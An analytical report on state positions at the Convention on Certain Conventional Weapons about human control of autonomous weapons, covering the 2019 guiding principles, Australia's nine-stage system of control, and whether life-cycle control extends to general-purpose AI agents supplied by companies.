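# Human control across a weapon's life cycle: state positions at the CCW and their reach to general-purpose AI agents

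## The Geneva talks, human control and the life cycle of a weapon

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Since 2014 governments have debated what limits such weapons need, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They broadly agree that humans must keep responsibility for the use of force, but disagree about who must exercise control and when. Many states and campaigners focus on the person who decides on an attack. Others, including Australia and the United Kingdom, hold a life-cycle account, in which people control a weapon through a series of decisions, from the first design requirement through testing, training and orders to the review afterwards. States developed this account for weapons that they order, pay for and test themselves, but armed forces now also use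 AI models that civilian companies built for general purposes.

### The convention and its expert group

States adopted the CCW in October 1980 to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself is mostly procedural, and five protocols contain the rules on weapons. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose another protocol, so the treaty can be extended to weapons that nobody had thought of in 1980. Advocates of new rules often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes that protocol as a ban adopted before anyone had used the weapon.

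The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference every five years. At the 2016 review conference they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems, the term CCW texts use. The group has met since 2017, and its meetings are open to all parties, observer states, international organisations and campaign groups. The GGE makes recommendations, but only the parties can adopt measures.

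The parties adopt texts by consensus, which in practice means that a text passes if no party objects. The convention has 128 parties, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), so each has something close to a veto over both procedure and substance. In November 2024 the parties had to hold their annual meeting informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the others restricted what observers could do, as Varella reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). Two years later, Russian objections turned a proposed mandate to "negotiate" an instrument into a mandate to "elaborate" one, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Varella and Løvold both want stronger rules and have little patience with consensus. The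 argument for consensus is that a treaty the main military powers refuse to join would mostly bind the states least likely to build the weapons. Any agreed sentence in a CCW document is therefore one that Washington, Moscow and the keenest supporters of a ban could all accept, and such sentences tend to leave the hardest questions open.

### Why the talks turned to human control

*The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's account of the 2019 sessions, describes how diplomats tried to define autonomous weapons by their technology but disagreed. India suggested defining them by a capacity to learn or to redefine a mission, which Costa Rica and Peru thought far too narrow. Russia wanted to discuss future systems with advanced AI and exclude existing ones. Many states concluded that they would make more progress by discussing what humans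 must do than by trying to define the technology.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) defend that turn to human control in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). A rule about human control does not go out of date when the hardware changes. It also directly addresses the worry that brought states to Geneva, that people might lose control over the use of force.

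The phrase "meaningful human control" remains contested. Many states and campaigners favour it as the standard, and it usually means that a person makes an informed decision close to the use of force, but no CCW text defines it. Australia and the United States have objected that "control" can mean several incompatible things, and the US prefers "human judgement". According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in 2019 the US delegation had "human control" removed from the GGE's report as a stand-alone phrase, although most states were using it.

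### What an autonomous weapon is

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives a good working definition of an autonomous weapon. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. None of this requires AI. Landmines work this way, and so do some loitering munitions (which circle over an area until they find something to hit) and the rapid-fire guns that defend warships against incoming missiles.

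The ICRC's definition does not cover autonomy in other functions, so a drone that flies itself to a location where a person picks the target is not an autonomous weapon. The definition also excludes decision-support systems, which analyse data or recommend actions, such as which targets to attack, but leave the decision to a person.

The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a type of target, an area and a period, but neither chooses nor knows exactly what it will hit, when, or who will be nearby. Armed forces have mostly limited this uncertainty. According to the ICRC, they generally use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, with an operator watching and able to intervene. Mines are the major exception, and their consequences led to separate treaties.

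### Three duties and a legal review

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all weapons. Three of its duties come up repeatedly in the Geneva debate.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. This is fairly easy with some targets. In one ICRC example, a weapon that responds to the sonar signature of a military submarine is unlikely to react to a merchant ship. But in another, a weapon set to respond to the kind of utility truck soldiers have borrowed may well strike a similar truck full of fleeing civilians.

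Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common unit, so someone has to weigh them for each attack, using what they know beforehand.

The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. The duty to cancel or suspend continues after the order is given, so an advance instruction alone will not satisfy it.

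All three duties fall on people, but with an autonomous weapon hours may pass between the last human act and the strike, so it matters when the "attack" begins. Some lawyers say it begins when the system detects or selects a target. Both the ICRC and Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger. If they are right, whoever activates the weapon must judge in advance every strike it might make across the whole area and period. That judgement is manageable only if the area is small, the period short and the list of targets narrow.

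Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions provides an earlier check. It obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer must be able to anticipate how the weapon will behave in normal use. The ICRC holds that the state must review the weapon again if a later modification changes its function or effects, such as machine-learning software that alters how it selects targets. Article 36 reviews are a meaningful safeguard, but they have known gaps. Each state conducts its own reviews at its own discretion, and in 2019 Austria pointed out that they do nothing to build a common standard. A panel of scientists added that reviewers may struggle to assess individual components that rely on machine learning.

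### Near the attack, or across the life cycle

A weapon's life cycle is the series of stages it passes through, from policy and research to use, review and retirement. In 2018 the GGE set out the phases, numbered 0 to 5, at which people could build in control. They are easiest to follow with a weapon that has no autonomy in choosing targets, such as a guided missile that a soldier fires at a tank in view. The table uses the GGE's phases to show the other decisions behind the soldier's decision to fire.

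| Phase | Decisions behind the shot | Who decides | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Study | What kind of missile the army needs, and against which targets | Defence ministry | Past fighting, reports on enemy armour |
| 1. Research and development | How the missile steers, how big the warhead is, what happens if guidance fails | Engineers working to the ministry's specification | Laboratory work, trial firings |
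| 2. Acquisition | Whether it works, whether it is lawful, whether to buy it | Test staff, lawyers, officials | Test results, the Article 36 review |
| 3. Deployment | Who may fire it, at what, and in which area | Instructors, planners, commanders | Training records, intelligence |
| 4. Use | Whether this is an enemy tank, who is near it, whether to fire now | The soldier and the immediate commander | What they see, what they hear by radio |
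| 5. After use | What the missile hit, and what needs to change | Commanders, investigators | Damage assessment, reports of civilian harm |

Supporters of the life-cycle account can point to almost any row. The soldier did not choose the size of the warhead and cannot change it. If the guidance fails one time in ten and nobody has told the soldier, aiming carefully gives less control than it appears to. What the missile does to the people around the tank is therefore partly settled before anyone looks through the sight.

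The counterargument is that nobody in phases 0 to 3 could have known that a bus would stop beside the tank, so only the people in phase 4 can apply the three duties to this tank on this road. Boulanin and colleagues agree that human involvement at earlier stages cannot substitute for control at the point of use, and they complain that diplomats have tended to treat the phases as equally important.

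The two camps are closer than this suggests. The study recommends three kinds of measures for the point of use: limits on the weapon (its targets, area and running time), limits on the surroundings (keeping civilians out), and a human who can supervise and step in. Much of this is possible only if engineers designed for it years earlier, since a commander cannot set a time limit on a weapon that has no timer. Both camps therefore need the early phases. They disagree about whether good work in phases 0 to 3 only supports the decision in phase 4 or can also make up for weak human control in that decision.

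That question matters when the weapon is autonomous. If the missile is replaced with a loitering munition that searches for tanks by itself, the soldier has one judgement to make in phase 4 instead of three, which is whether to release it over this area for this long. People make the other judgements when they set the target profile, test the weapon and give the orders. At the workshop behind the 2020 study, some experts thought this could eventually be acceptable, because the user has to do less during an attack as the machine improves. Others held that IHL requires a person to make judgements of value and context, however good the machine becomes. Better technology will not settle that disagreement, because it is about what the law requires.

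### General-purpose agents and who supplies them

A general-purpose agent is an AI system that plans and acts through software tools. It is built on a model trained for many tasks and was not designed for one military function. The model is typically a very large neural network that a company has trained on text, computer code and images, and then trained further to follow instructions. Other software gives the model access to tools such as search, databases and a place to run programs. An analyst can then ask, in ordinary language, which vehicles in last night's satellite pictures have moved since the day before. The agent breaks the request into steps, carries them out, looks at the results and writes an answer. The same model may be in use for civilian work, such as accounting, at the same time.

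Engineers wrote or trained the missile's software to do one thing, against a specification, and testers could try it on the targets it would meet. An agent, however, gets its task only when someone instructs it, so nobody can list every task in advance, and good results on one task are weak evidence about the next. Its behaviour also depends on the wording of the request, the data within reach and the tools someone has connected, all of which are outside the model. A company may also replace the model several times in the period that a ministry would need to buy a missile.

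The supply chain usually has four parties. The model developer chooses the training data, trains and tests the model, and sets terms for its use. An integrator, often a defence software company, connects the model to military data and tools and builds the user interface. The defence ministry buys the result, reviews it and writes the rules for using it. The operator gives it tasks and acts on its output. Each party may know things the others don't. For example, the ministry may not know how the developer trained the model, and the developer may never see how the ministry uses it in classified work.

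A general-purpose agent differs from the civilian parts that ministries have always bought because it interprets orders and judges, for example, which of forty vehicles looks hostile. No one asks the maker of a missile's commercial chips about proportionality, but a chip does neither of these things, and the ministry still specified what the whole missile had to do.

If such an agent only proposes targets and a person decides, it is a decision-support system, which the definitions of autonomous weapons used in Geneva exclude. But Boulanin and colleagues warn that if the user merely rubber-stamps the system's list of targets, the result could be an autonomous weapon masquerading as a remote-controlled one. On that view, the classification depends on how the operator uses the list, during busy periods as well as in demonstrations, and cannot be determined by examining the software alone.

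If such an agent replaces the missile in the table, the ministry did not write the requirement in phase 0, because there was no military requirement, and it did not direct the research in phase 1. It may become involved only at phase 2, when it receives a finished product whose training it did not see and whose next version it does not schedule. In the life-cycle account, control is the sum of human decisions across all these phases, which assumes a state that commissions the weapon and can answer for each of them. It is unclear whether this account still works when a civilian company made the early decisions for other purposes and kept most of the evidence.

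## The 2019 guiding principle on human–machine interaction

The life-cycle account is based on the eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons that the CCW parties adopted in November 2019, with none opposed. Two of the principles extend the human role over a weapon's whole life. Under principle (b), people remain responsible for decisions on using weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and states should consider this "across the entire life cycle". Principle (c) covers human–machine interaction. The parties left that term undefined, and it includes more or less anything people do to shape, direct or stop a weapon.

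Under principle (c), human–machine interaction should ensure that the "potential use" of these weapons complies with international law, particularly IHL. The interaction "may take various forms", and states may place it at "various stages of the life cycle". When states decide how much interaction a weapon needs, and of what quality, they should consider several factors, including the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the whole system.

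### How the principle came about

The idea started as a slide that Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the GGE in 2018, showed delegates. The "sunrise slide", as it became known, was a diagram of where people and machines interact in four areas: research and development, testing, deployment and command, and use (including the chance to abort). The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) records that some delegations wanted to add an earlier stage for national policy and the decision to buy, or a later one for assessing what the weapon had done. By the end of August the list had grown to six phases, which delegates called "touch points" and which are the ones in the example of the soldier's missile shot.

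Delegates thought that engineers should design the hardware and software so that an operator can exercise control, and that people, not the system, should set and change the mission. Operators should know how the weapon behaves and whether it suits the place where they will use it. Investigators should be able to establish afterwards who was accountable, which might require the system to record its actions. Some delegations concluded that no single touch point could describe the human role, and that the group should stop looking for a "silver bullet" such as the phrase "human in the loop". They thought that spreading control over many points did not dilute responsibility, because people remained accountable at each one.

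These views appear in a summary that Gill issued under his own responsibility as chair. In the part of the report adopted by consensus, the group recorded only that it had "considered" the touch points. That part also contained ten "possible guiding principles". One of them already had the line about responsibility across the life cycle, but none covered human–machine interaction.

Vocabulary was one obstacle. Gill had listed four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns that delegations were using. These could combine into 192 requirements, from preserving a minimum level of human participation to exerting substantive human control.

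The next chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, tried to turn the discussion into text. According to the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), his May draft arranged proposed conclusions as sub-points under the existing principles, and his June draft suggested making some of them new principles. That year's talks produced one new principle. Acheson's *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control over weapons* (2019) reports that the last meeting in August ran until 03:08. As Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin explain, the United States would not accept "human control", so the umbrella term became "human–machine interaction", which both sides of the argument about control could accept.

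The new principle became (c), and the principle on accountability, which had been (c) in 2018, became (d). The parties also dropped the word "possible". The ICRC (2019) welcomed the new principle.

### What each clause asks of a state

The wording is easier to test against one of the weapons that delegates examined in 2018, an anti-tank artillery round carrying two metal slugs with heat and radar sensors. A person chooses the target area and fires. The sensors scan a circle 200 metres across, and the warhead attacks if they detect a target and destroys itself if they don't. Nobody can call it back once the slugs are released. By then the round had been in service for fifteen years, and two states had approved it in legal reviews.

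The words "may take various forms" require very little. A state must have some human–machine interaction, but choosing an area on a map and approving each target by hand both qualify. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, recall a much worse example, in which a person simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates that it is time. On its face, the clause covers this too, because the person is interacting with a machine. The clause contains no minimum that would rule the practice out, so any minimum has to come from elsewhere in the principle.

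The reference to "various stages" lets a state count the work of engineers, testers and trainers as part of the human role. This is plainly right for the anti-tank round, because engineers decided which sensor readings would count as a tank and what would happen if none appeared. But the clause does not require interaction at every stage, rank the stages, or settle whether great care at one can make up for very little at another. States discussed the type and degree of control for each stage in 2019 but could not agree. A state with an elaborate scheme (Australia's has nine stages) and a state that does little beyond a legal review can both claim to follow the principle.

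The requirement that interaction "should ensure" lawful use is more demanding because "ensure" refers to a result. A state whose testing and training do not produce lawful use has to change something. However, "should" is weaker than the "must" in principle (b).

The phrase "potential use" in principle (c) points to the uses that someone can foresee, which are also the subject of an Article 36 review. The ICRC distinguishes between indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if, in the normal or expected circumstances of use, its users cannot direct it at a military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. An attack with a lawful weapon can still be indiscriminate because of the circumstances at the time. Two states concluded that the anti-tank round is not indiscriminate by nature, but a gunner who fires it at a road where tractors are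 moving among the tanks may still break the law, and the safety of the people nearby depends on that actual use.

The second sentence obliges a state to consider certain factors but does not specify what should follow from them. "Operational context" could mean the valley in front of a gunner on a particular afternoon or, as the British non-profit Article 36 observed in its *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), just that the system will be used at sea. The other factor, the characteristics of the system "as a whole", matters more in practice than it first appears. Most weapons consist of subsystems, and good test results for one of them do not establish how the complete weapon behaves. If one subsystem is an AI model that a ministry bought from a company, the company's tests cover only part of what the state should consider.

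It is uncertain whether such a model comes under the principle. Principle (c) applies to weapons based on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", and states had not agreed what those were. In 2018 delegates discussed whether their mandate covered a learning system that only offers options, but did not settle the question. The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) proposed that the group address decision aids too. Under this proposal, a commander could rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective if doing so was compatible with the duty to reduce risk to civilians. That would depend on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, how much weight the commander gives to other information, and how urgent the decision is.

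### Responsibility across the life cycle

Principle (b) requires a person to answer for the outcome, which principle (c) does not. Together, they allow states to distribute the work of control over many stages, provided that human responsibility is kept throughout. This makes the life-cycle account attractive, but its appeal depends on whether people actually bear responsibility at each stage.

The American commentary gives the fullest account of individual responsibility. It holds designers, developers, officials who authorise purchases, commanders and operators each responsible for their own decisions "governed by IHL". Under the commentary, however, an individual's duties depend on their role and authority, their decisions must be judged by the information available at the time, and unintended harm from an accident or a malfunction is not, as such, a violation of IHL.

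Suppose the anti-tank round hits an ambulance because its sensors misidentify the vehicle as armoured. The designer worked to the specification, and the testers used no ambulances in their trials. The legal reviewer relied on those trials, and the gunner relied on the manual. If each of them acted reasonably on what they knew, there may be no violation for which anyone can be held to account, although people were responsible at every stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini foresee a defence of this kind, in which everyone in the chain points to their limited part and to the complexity of the system.

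Richard Moyes, who wrote Article 36's commentary, thinks the life-cycle line in principle (b) adds little because it does not deal with this problem. He distinguishes being accountable from being responsible. The chain of command can make a commander accountable for a strike that the commander could not reasonably have foreseen, because the institution had authorised a system with too much freedom to act. He fears that armed forces may, over time, spread accountability and responsibility so widely that no one bears either, and the British and Australian papers to the GGE seemed to lean that way. Moyes blames the management structure for this rather than the machine.

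The 2018 delegates would answer that accountability connects the touch points. It can if people at each stage leave records that let someone else trace the mistake to its source, but principles (b) and (c) do not require such records. A ministry could probably order its contractor to hand over the trial reports for the round. It would have a harder time getting the development records for a component whose maker regards them as trade secrets.

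### Can earlier stages replace a judgement near the attack?

The main critics accept that testing and training have some use, but they argue that people at those stages lack the facts they would need to apply the law. The ICRC describes one soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands, and another who is about to shoulder a weapon and fire. The law protects the first soldier but not the second, even though their movements may look similar to a sensor. A person's status can also change within seconds, and an engineer cannot know in advance which soldier the weapon will encounter.

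The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) explains why better engineering does not remove the difficulty. Reliability measures how often a system fails, while predictability is how well one can foresee its performance in a particular circumstance. An autonomous weapon's performance depends on surroundings that the designer does not control, so it can pass its trials and still be unpredictable on a given road. Limits on where and how long it operates help, but someone has to set them with that road in mind.

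Article 36 would base the rules on the same elements. *'Autonomous' weapons* (Minor, 2020) starts with the time, place and target of an individual attack. A self-destruct mechanism may help a commander keep to a time limit, but Minor treats it as a support for control rather than control itself.

Amoroso and Tamburrini call for better training and more understandable machines, but deny that these are a "panacea". They quote Estonia and Finland, who had called the last human interaction before a weapon delivers force "the most critical point". They mainly criticize the Dutch government's "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control by planning the operation. They concede that this can work for a target that planners have already identified and mapped, but argue that it fails for targets that turn up later, especially when a munition loiters for a long time over a place where civilians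 live. The state still owes those civilians a duty of care, but its agents have given up the means to influence what happens to them.

As a remedy they set out five levels of human control:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can veto.
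5. A program selects and attacks by itself after activation.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the top two levels of human control the default and reject the fifth outright. States could agree on exceptions that allow the third and fourth, for example to let a supervised system shoot down incoming rockets.

The anti-tank round seems to belong on the fifth level, even though it searches only a small circle and two states found it lawful. The ICRC's approach, based on strict limits at activation, could probably accommodate it. The critics therefore agree that earlier stages cannot replace a judgement about the attack itself, but disagree about how late the last judgement must come. Delegates had the same argument in 2019. Some held that a human judgement must be reasonably close in time to the attack to remain valid. Others pointed out that operators of many existing weapons cannot supervise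 them in real time, and that every weapon has a point after which nobody can intervene. That is true, but the time after that point ranges from a second or so for a bullet to possibly hours for a loitering munition without a working data link.

Defenders of principle (c) can reply that it refers to operational context. If states must consider that context when deciding how much interaction a weapon needs, they cannot settle everything during development. Even Moyes reads it as implying that at least some of the interaction should happen where someone can consider the context. This rules out the crudest life-cycle position, in which a state builds a weapon well, tests it thoroughly and then uses it without further human involvement.

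The principle settles little else. A ministry could write "open sea, little civilian shipping" into a requirement ten years before anyone fires the weapon, and truthfully say it had considered the operational context. Under principle (c), the United States proposed testing, training and clear user interfaces. These measures are sensible, but none requires anyone to examine the place where a particular attack will happen. The United States addressed that in the same paper under principle (a), on the application of IHL, where it told users to estimate civilian harm from what they know about civilians in the area while the weapon is operating, and to take feasible precautions, such as monitoring the weapon.

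Principle (c) requires compliance with international law, and international humanitarian law (IHL) places duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. In its 2019 report, the group also agreed that human judgement is essential for lawful use. A state therefore cannot satisfy the principle with good engineering alone. But how close to the attack the judgement must be depends on IHL, and states disagree about what IHL requires.

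Principle (c) still holds as an account of where human influence enters, despite the objection. But a government cannot cite the principle as evidence that it has enough control over an attack, because the principle sets no minimum. Moyes called it a "placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere", and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Commentary for the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2020) repeated this judgment. The campaign wanted states to consider limits on, among other things, the time between a person's legal assessment and the use of force. The principle would need content of this sort to set a standard that anyone could fail to meet.

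### Legal status

The parties endorsed the principles in the final report of their November 2019 meeting, which they adopted by consensus after considerable debate, according to the Arms Control Association. The report is not a protocol, so a state that disregards principle (c) breaches no treaty by doing so. The states also affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so accepting them did not commit any state to later rules, including the draft rules the GGE worked on up to 2026.

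Any legal force the principle has comes from the law it refers to, which differs from state to state. The United States, for example, is not a party to Additional Protocol I and does not regard the Article 36 duty to review weapons as customary law. It could still accept the principle on legal reviews, because the text refers only to obligations that states already have. The phrase "applicable international law" in principle (c) likewise refers only to law that already applies to each state.

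Governments soon disagreed about what they had adopted. France and Germany presented the list as a political declaration through a diplomatic group called the Alliance for Multilateralism. According to Laura Bruun's account of the 2020 session, France and Finland considered the principles ready for states to put into practice at home, while the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, wanted more work on them first. At the same session, which Russia did not attend, there was some agreement in favour of the life-cycle view, as states accepted that human control is a process and not a single action.

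The principles are addressed to states and place no duties on companies. This already mattered in 2018, when the engineer Mary Cummings told the GGE that the civilian world dominated artificial intelligence and that military establishments were seeking help from multinational companies. The group's report that year encouraged independent ethics reviews during research and the sharing of experience with certification, with allowance for commercial secrecy in both cases. A state that builds a weapon around a company's model still has to ensure that the weapon is used lawfully. Principle (c) gives the state no claim on the supplier, so if it needs to know how the company trained and tested the model, it has to get that information through a contract or its own legislation.

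## Australia's system of control

In March 2019, eight months before the parties adopted principle (c), Australia gave the GGE a much more detailed account of control across a weapon's life cycle. Its working paper, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.2), set out how the country controls military force in general and how autonomous weapons could fit within the same arrangements. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) records that the delegation described a system that "incrementally builds upon itself", with each stage of a weapon's life adding to the existing controls.

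The paper also supported Australia's diplomatic position that a ban was premature. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2022) quotes the country's argument that no specific ban is needed "at this time" if states uphold existing law. That argument is stronger if existing controls already work. In 2015, however, an Australian Senate committee was not convinced that existing law alone should govern these weapons, and recommended that the government support an international regime for them. Human Rights Watch (2024) later urged Australia to back a legal requirement for meaningful human control, arguing that weapons without it delegate life-and-death decisions to machines.

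### The nine stages

Devitt and Copeland name the nine stages, as does *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), a technical report from DSTG, the research arm of Australia's defence department. Lauren Sanders, a legal researcher who spent decades in the Australian Army as a signals and legal officer, gives a fuller description in *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (2024). Sanders explains the system's purpose and some of its main controls.

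The table applies the stages to an imaginary loitering munition that searches for the radars of mobile air-defence units. Only the stage names come from Australia. The other columns are a reconstruction from Sanders's description and ordinary military practice, and the Australian Defence Force (ADF) may divide the work differently.

| Stage | Who acts | What they decide | How it binds the next stage |
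|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | Ministers, policy staff, lawyers | Whether to seek such a weapon, and that it may attack radars but not people | Designers must work within these limits |
| 2. Design and development | Defence engineers, the contractor | How it recognises a radar, how long it flies, whether a crew can recall it | Testers measure the design against the requirement |
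| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | Test staff, Article 36 reviewers | How often it picks the wrong object, and in what conditions its use would be lawful | The service may accept it only on those conditions |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | The service that will own it, instructors | Whether to accept it, and what crews must know | Planners may choose only a certified weapon |
| 5. Pre-deployment selection | Operational planners | Whether it suits this operation | The force takes this weapon, in this version |
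| 6. Weapon use parameters | Planners, technical staff, legal advisers | Which radars it may attack, where and for how long | Crews train with these settings |
| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | Unit commanders, instructors | Whether this crew is ready to use it in this theatre | Commanders may assign only certified crews |
| 8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force | Government, commanders, legal advisers | The rules of engagement, the targeting directives, whether to launch | Records of the attack go to the evaluators |
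| 9. After-action evaluation | Commanders, analysts, investigators | What it hit, and what has to change | Changes go back to any earlier stage |

Suppose the tests at stage three show that the munition sometimes mistakes an airport's weather radar for a military one. The lawyers then approve it only for use away from airports, instructors teach that limit, and planners draw the search area accordingly. Later stages can narrow what earlier ones allowed but should not widen it. If the munition still hits the wrong radar, the evaluators can send the problem back to the designers, the lawyers or the trainers. Sanders notes that the full sequence may take decades, so the people who set the first requirement will often have left before anyone fires the weapon.

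Australia's list covers operations in more detail than the GGE's. Stages five to eight concern preparing for and controlling a particular deployment, a period the GGE's list divides into only two phases. But no stage is devoted to the individual attack. The closest is stage eight, which seems to include rules of engagement (orders on when and how troops may use force) and targeting directives. The ADF also has a six-step process for applying the law to particular targets, and Sanders thinks this process fits with the system.

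### A strike with no human input after deployment

Sanders concludes from the scheme that, with appropriate design choices and controls on deployment, a fully autonomous weapon could carry out lethal strikes in full compliance with the law, without human intervention after the decision to deploy it. Many supporters of meaningful human control would reject that conclusion. General Angus Campbell, as chief of the ADF, expressed the underlying idea more cautiously in a remark quoted by DSTG, saying that human discretion at some point was important, "but that point of interface will vary".

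The argument assumes that people can make the legally required judgements in advance if they know enough about every attack those judgements cover. A commander learns from tests what the weapon is likely to hit and how often it errs. Limits on area and time keep the range of possible attacks small. If the information is good and the limits hold, a person watching the weapon after launch would have no legal judgement left to make.

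Sanders uses proportionality, a hard test for this argument, as an example. The military value of a strike changes with the situation, the time, the place and the surroundings. Under the system of control, a restriction set during programming or deployment could therefore prevent strikes when nobody can adequately assess those factors.

An example shows what such a restriction would have to do. Planners release the radar-hunting munition over a valley for two hours so that aircraft can pass safely. They expect few civilians there and judge that protecting the aircraft justifies the risk. After forty minutes, the commander cancels the flight. The radar is still a military objective, but destroying it now gains much less, and a family has just parked beside it. If well engineered, the munition may detect the car and break off. But its sensors cannot detect that the flight has been cancelled,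 so a programmed rule about uncertain situations would not respond to that change.

The restriction works better if planners apply it before launch. They would need to be satisfied that the worst civilian harm they can reasonably expect in the search area would not be excessive, even at the lowest military value the target could plausibly have during the flight. That may be easy for a twenty-minute flight over open sea, but it is not easy in the valley, where planners should shorten the mission, keep a way to recall the munition, or choose another weapon.

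The commander knows about the cancelled flight and still has a legal duty to cancel or suspend a disproportionate attack. But whether anyone can stop the munition in the air depends partly on whether the engineers built in a recall link at stage two. This is a good reason to take the early stages seriously, but control at those stages supports human control during the attack and does not replace it.

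Sanders's claim is defensible in a narrow form. A weapon can lawfully strike without further human input if a commander can foresee the relevant facts well enough for the whole time it operates, which is close to the ICRC's approach of strict limits at activation. The claim is much weaker if "deployment" means leaving the munition to operate in a theatre of war, perhaps for months, because nobody would have judged the risk to people at the place it strikes, however thorough the testing.

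### What Sanders finds missing

Sanders considers the scheme a useful framework that still needs legal standards. The nine stages set out when officials should ask whether a weapon is lawful, but not what counts as a good enough answer. Testers can measure how often a rifle bullet hits its target at a given distance, but a reviewer of the radar munition has to decide how often it may mistake a weather radar for a military one and how reliably it must break off an attack when civilians come near. Article 36 sets no figure for either, and a rate of one error in a thousand could be reckless over a city even if it were acceptable at sea.

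Sanders sees these as policy decisions about how much legal risk a state will accept, and states have hardly explored them. States must also decide which rules depend so much on context that a person has to apply them in real time. Another gap is in how officials enforce earlier limits at later stages. They need a way to do this because a restriction on flying near airports has no effect if it is recorded in a legal memorandum but left out of the targeting directive.

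The reviewer of an autonomous weapon has to accept an error rate for distinguishing targets from non-targets, a decision that a soldier would otherwise make on the spot. Without a numerical threshold, two conscientious reviewers could choose very different rates. Australia could fairly reply that lawyers who review conventional weapons rarely have numerical thresholds either, but a weapon such as a rifle leaves the soldier to identify the target.

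Sanders also observes that the scheme mostly redescribes how a modern military already buys weapons and controls force. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Capability Manual* (2022) supports this. It divides procurement into four phases. Staff first develop a strategy and early concepts, then reduce the risks and settle the requirements, then buy the equipment, and finally operate it until they retire it. Most of the first four stages of the system of control fit easily into those phases, and the later stages resemble the preparations armed forces make for any operation.

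Staff already understand the process, and following it costs little extra. The danger is that Defence (the department and the ADF together) could claim to have a system for controlling autonomy without changing anything. The legal review is a good place to check for this. Sanders and Copeland (2020) explain in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that some states carry out one review near the end of acquisition, which suits traditional weapons. An autonomous weapon may need reviews throughout its life. If a software update two years after purchase changes how the munition recognises radars and nobody reopens the review, Defence has only renamed its old process.

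Sanders's last concern is that people at each stage may assume that legal compliance is someone else's responsibility, especially when they trust the machine too much. Richard Moyes had raised a similar worry about the guiding principles. Participants at the 2019 workshop behind DSTG's report, which drew 104 people from 45 organisations, also struggled to say who was "in command" of an AI system, whether its programmer, its buyer, the person who deployed it or the person who relied on it.

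DSTG's report also describes the opposite danger, that the operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Both problems can arise in the same case, as when twenty people share the decisions that led to a bad strike but the investigation concentrates on the corporal who launched the munition. Partnerships with other countries make responsibility even harder to trace. *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, by Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, identifies allocating responsibility across national and organisational boundaries as a challenge for AUKUS, Australia's defence technology partnership with the UK and the US.

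### Why the layers must be independent

The natural argument for a layered system is that several imperfect checks can together be very good. If an engineer misses a fault, a tester may find it, and if the tester misses it, the lawyer or the commander may still catch it. The layers give less protection if the checks tend to fail together.

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose four checks each miss 10% of faults. If the checks are independent, the share of faults that passes all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all four rest on the same faulty evidence and miss the fault, and that they are independent the other 95% of the time. The share that passes all four becomes 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.0001), or about 5%, roughly 500 times as many. The table shows the results of two ways officials might then try to improve the system.

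| Arrangement | Faults that get through |
|---|---|
| Four independent checks, each missing 10% | 0.01% |
| The same four, with a 5% chance of shared faulty evidence | 5.01% |
| As above, but each check otherwise misses only 1% | 5.00% |
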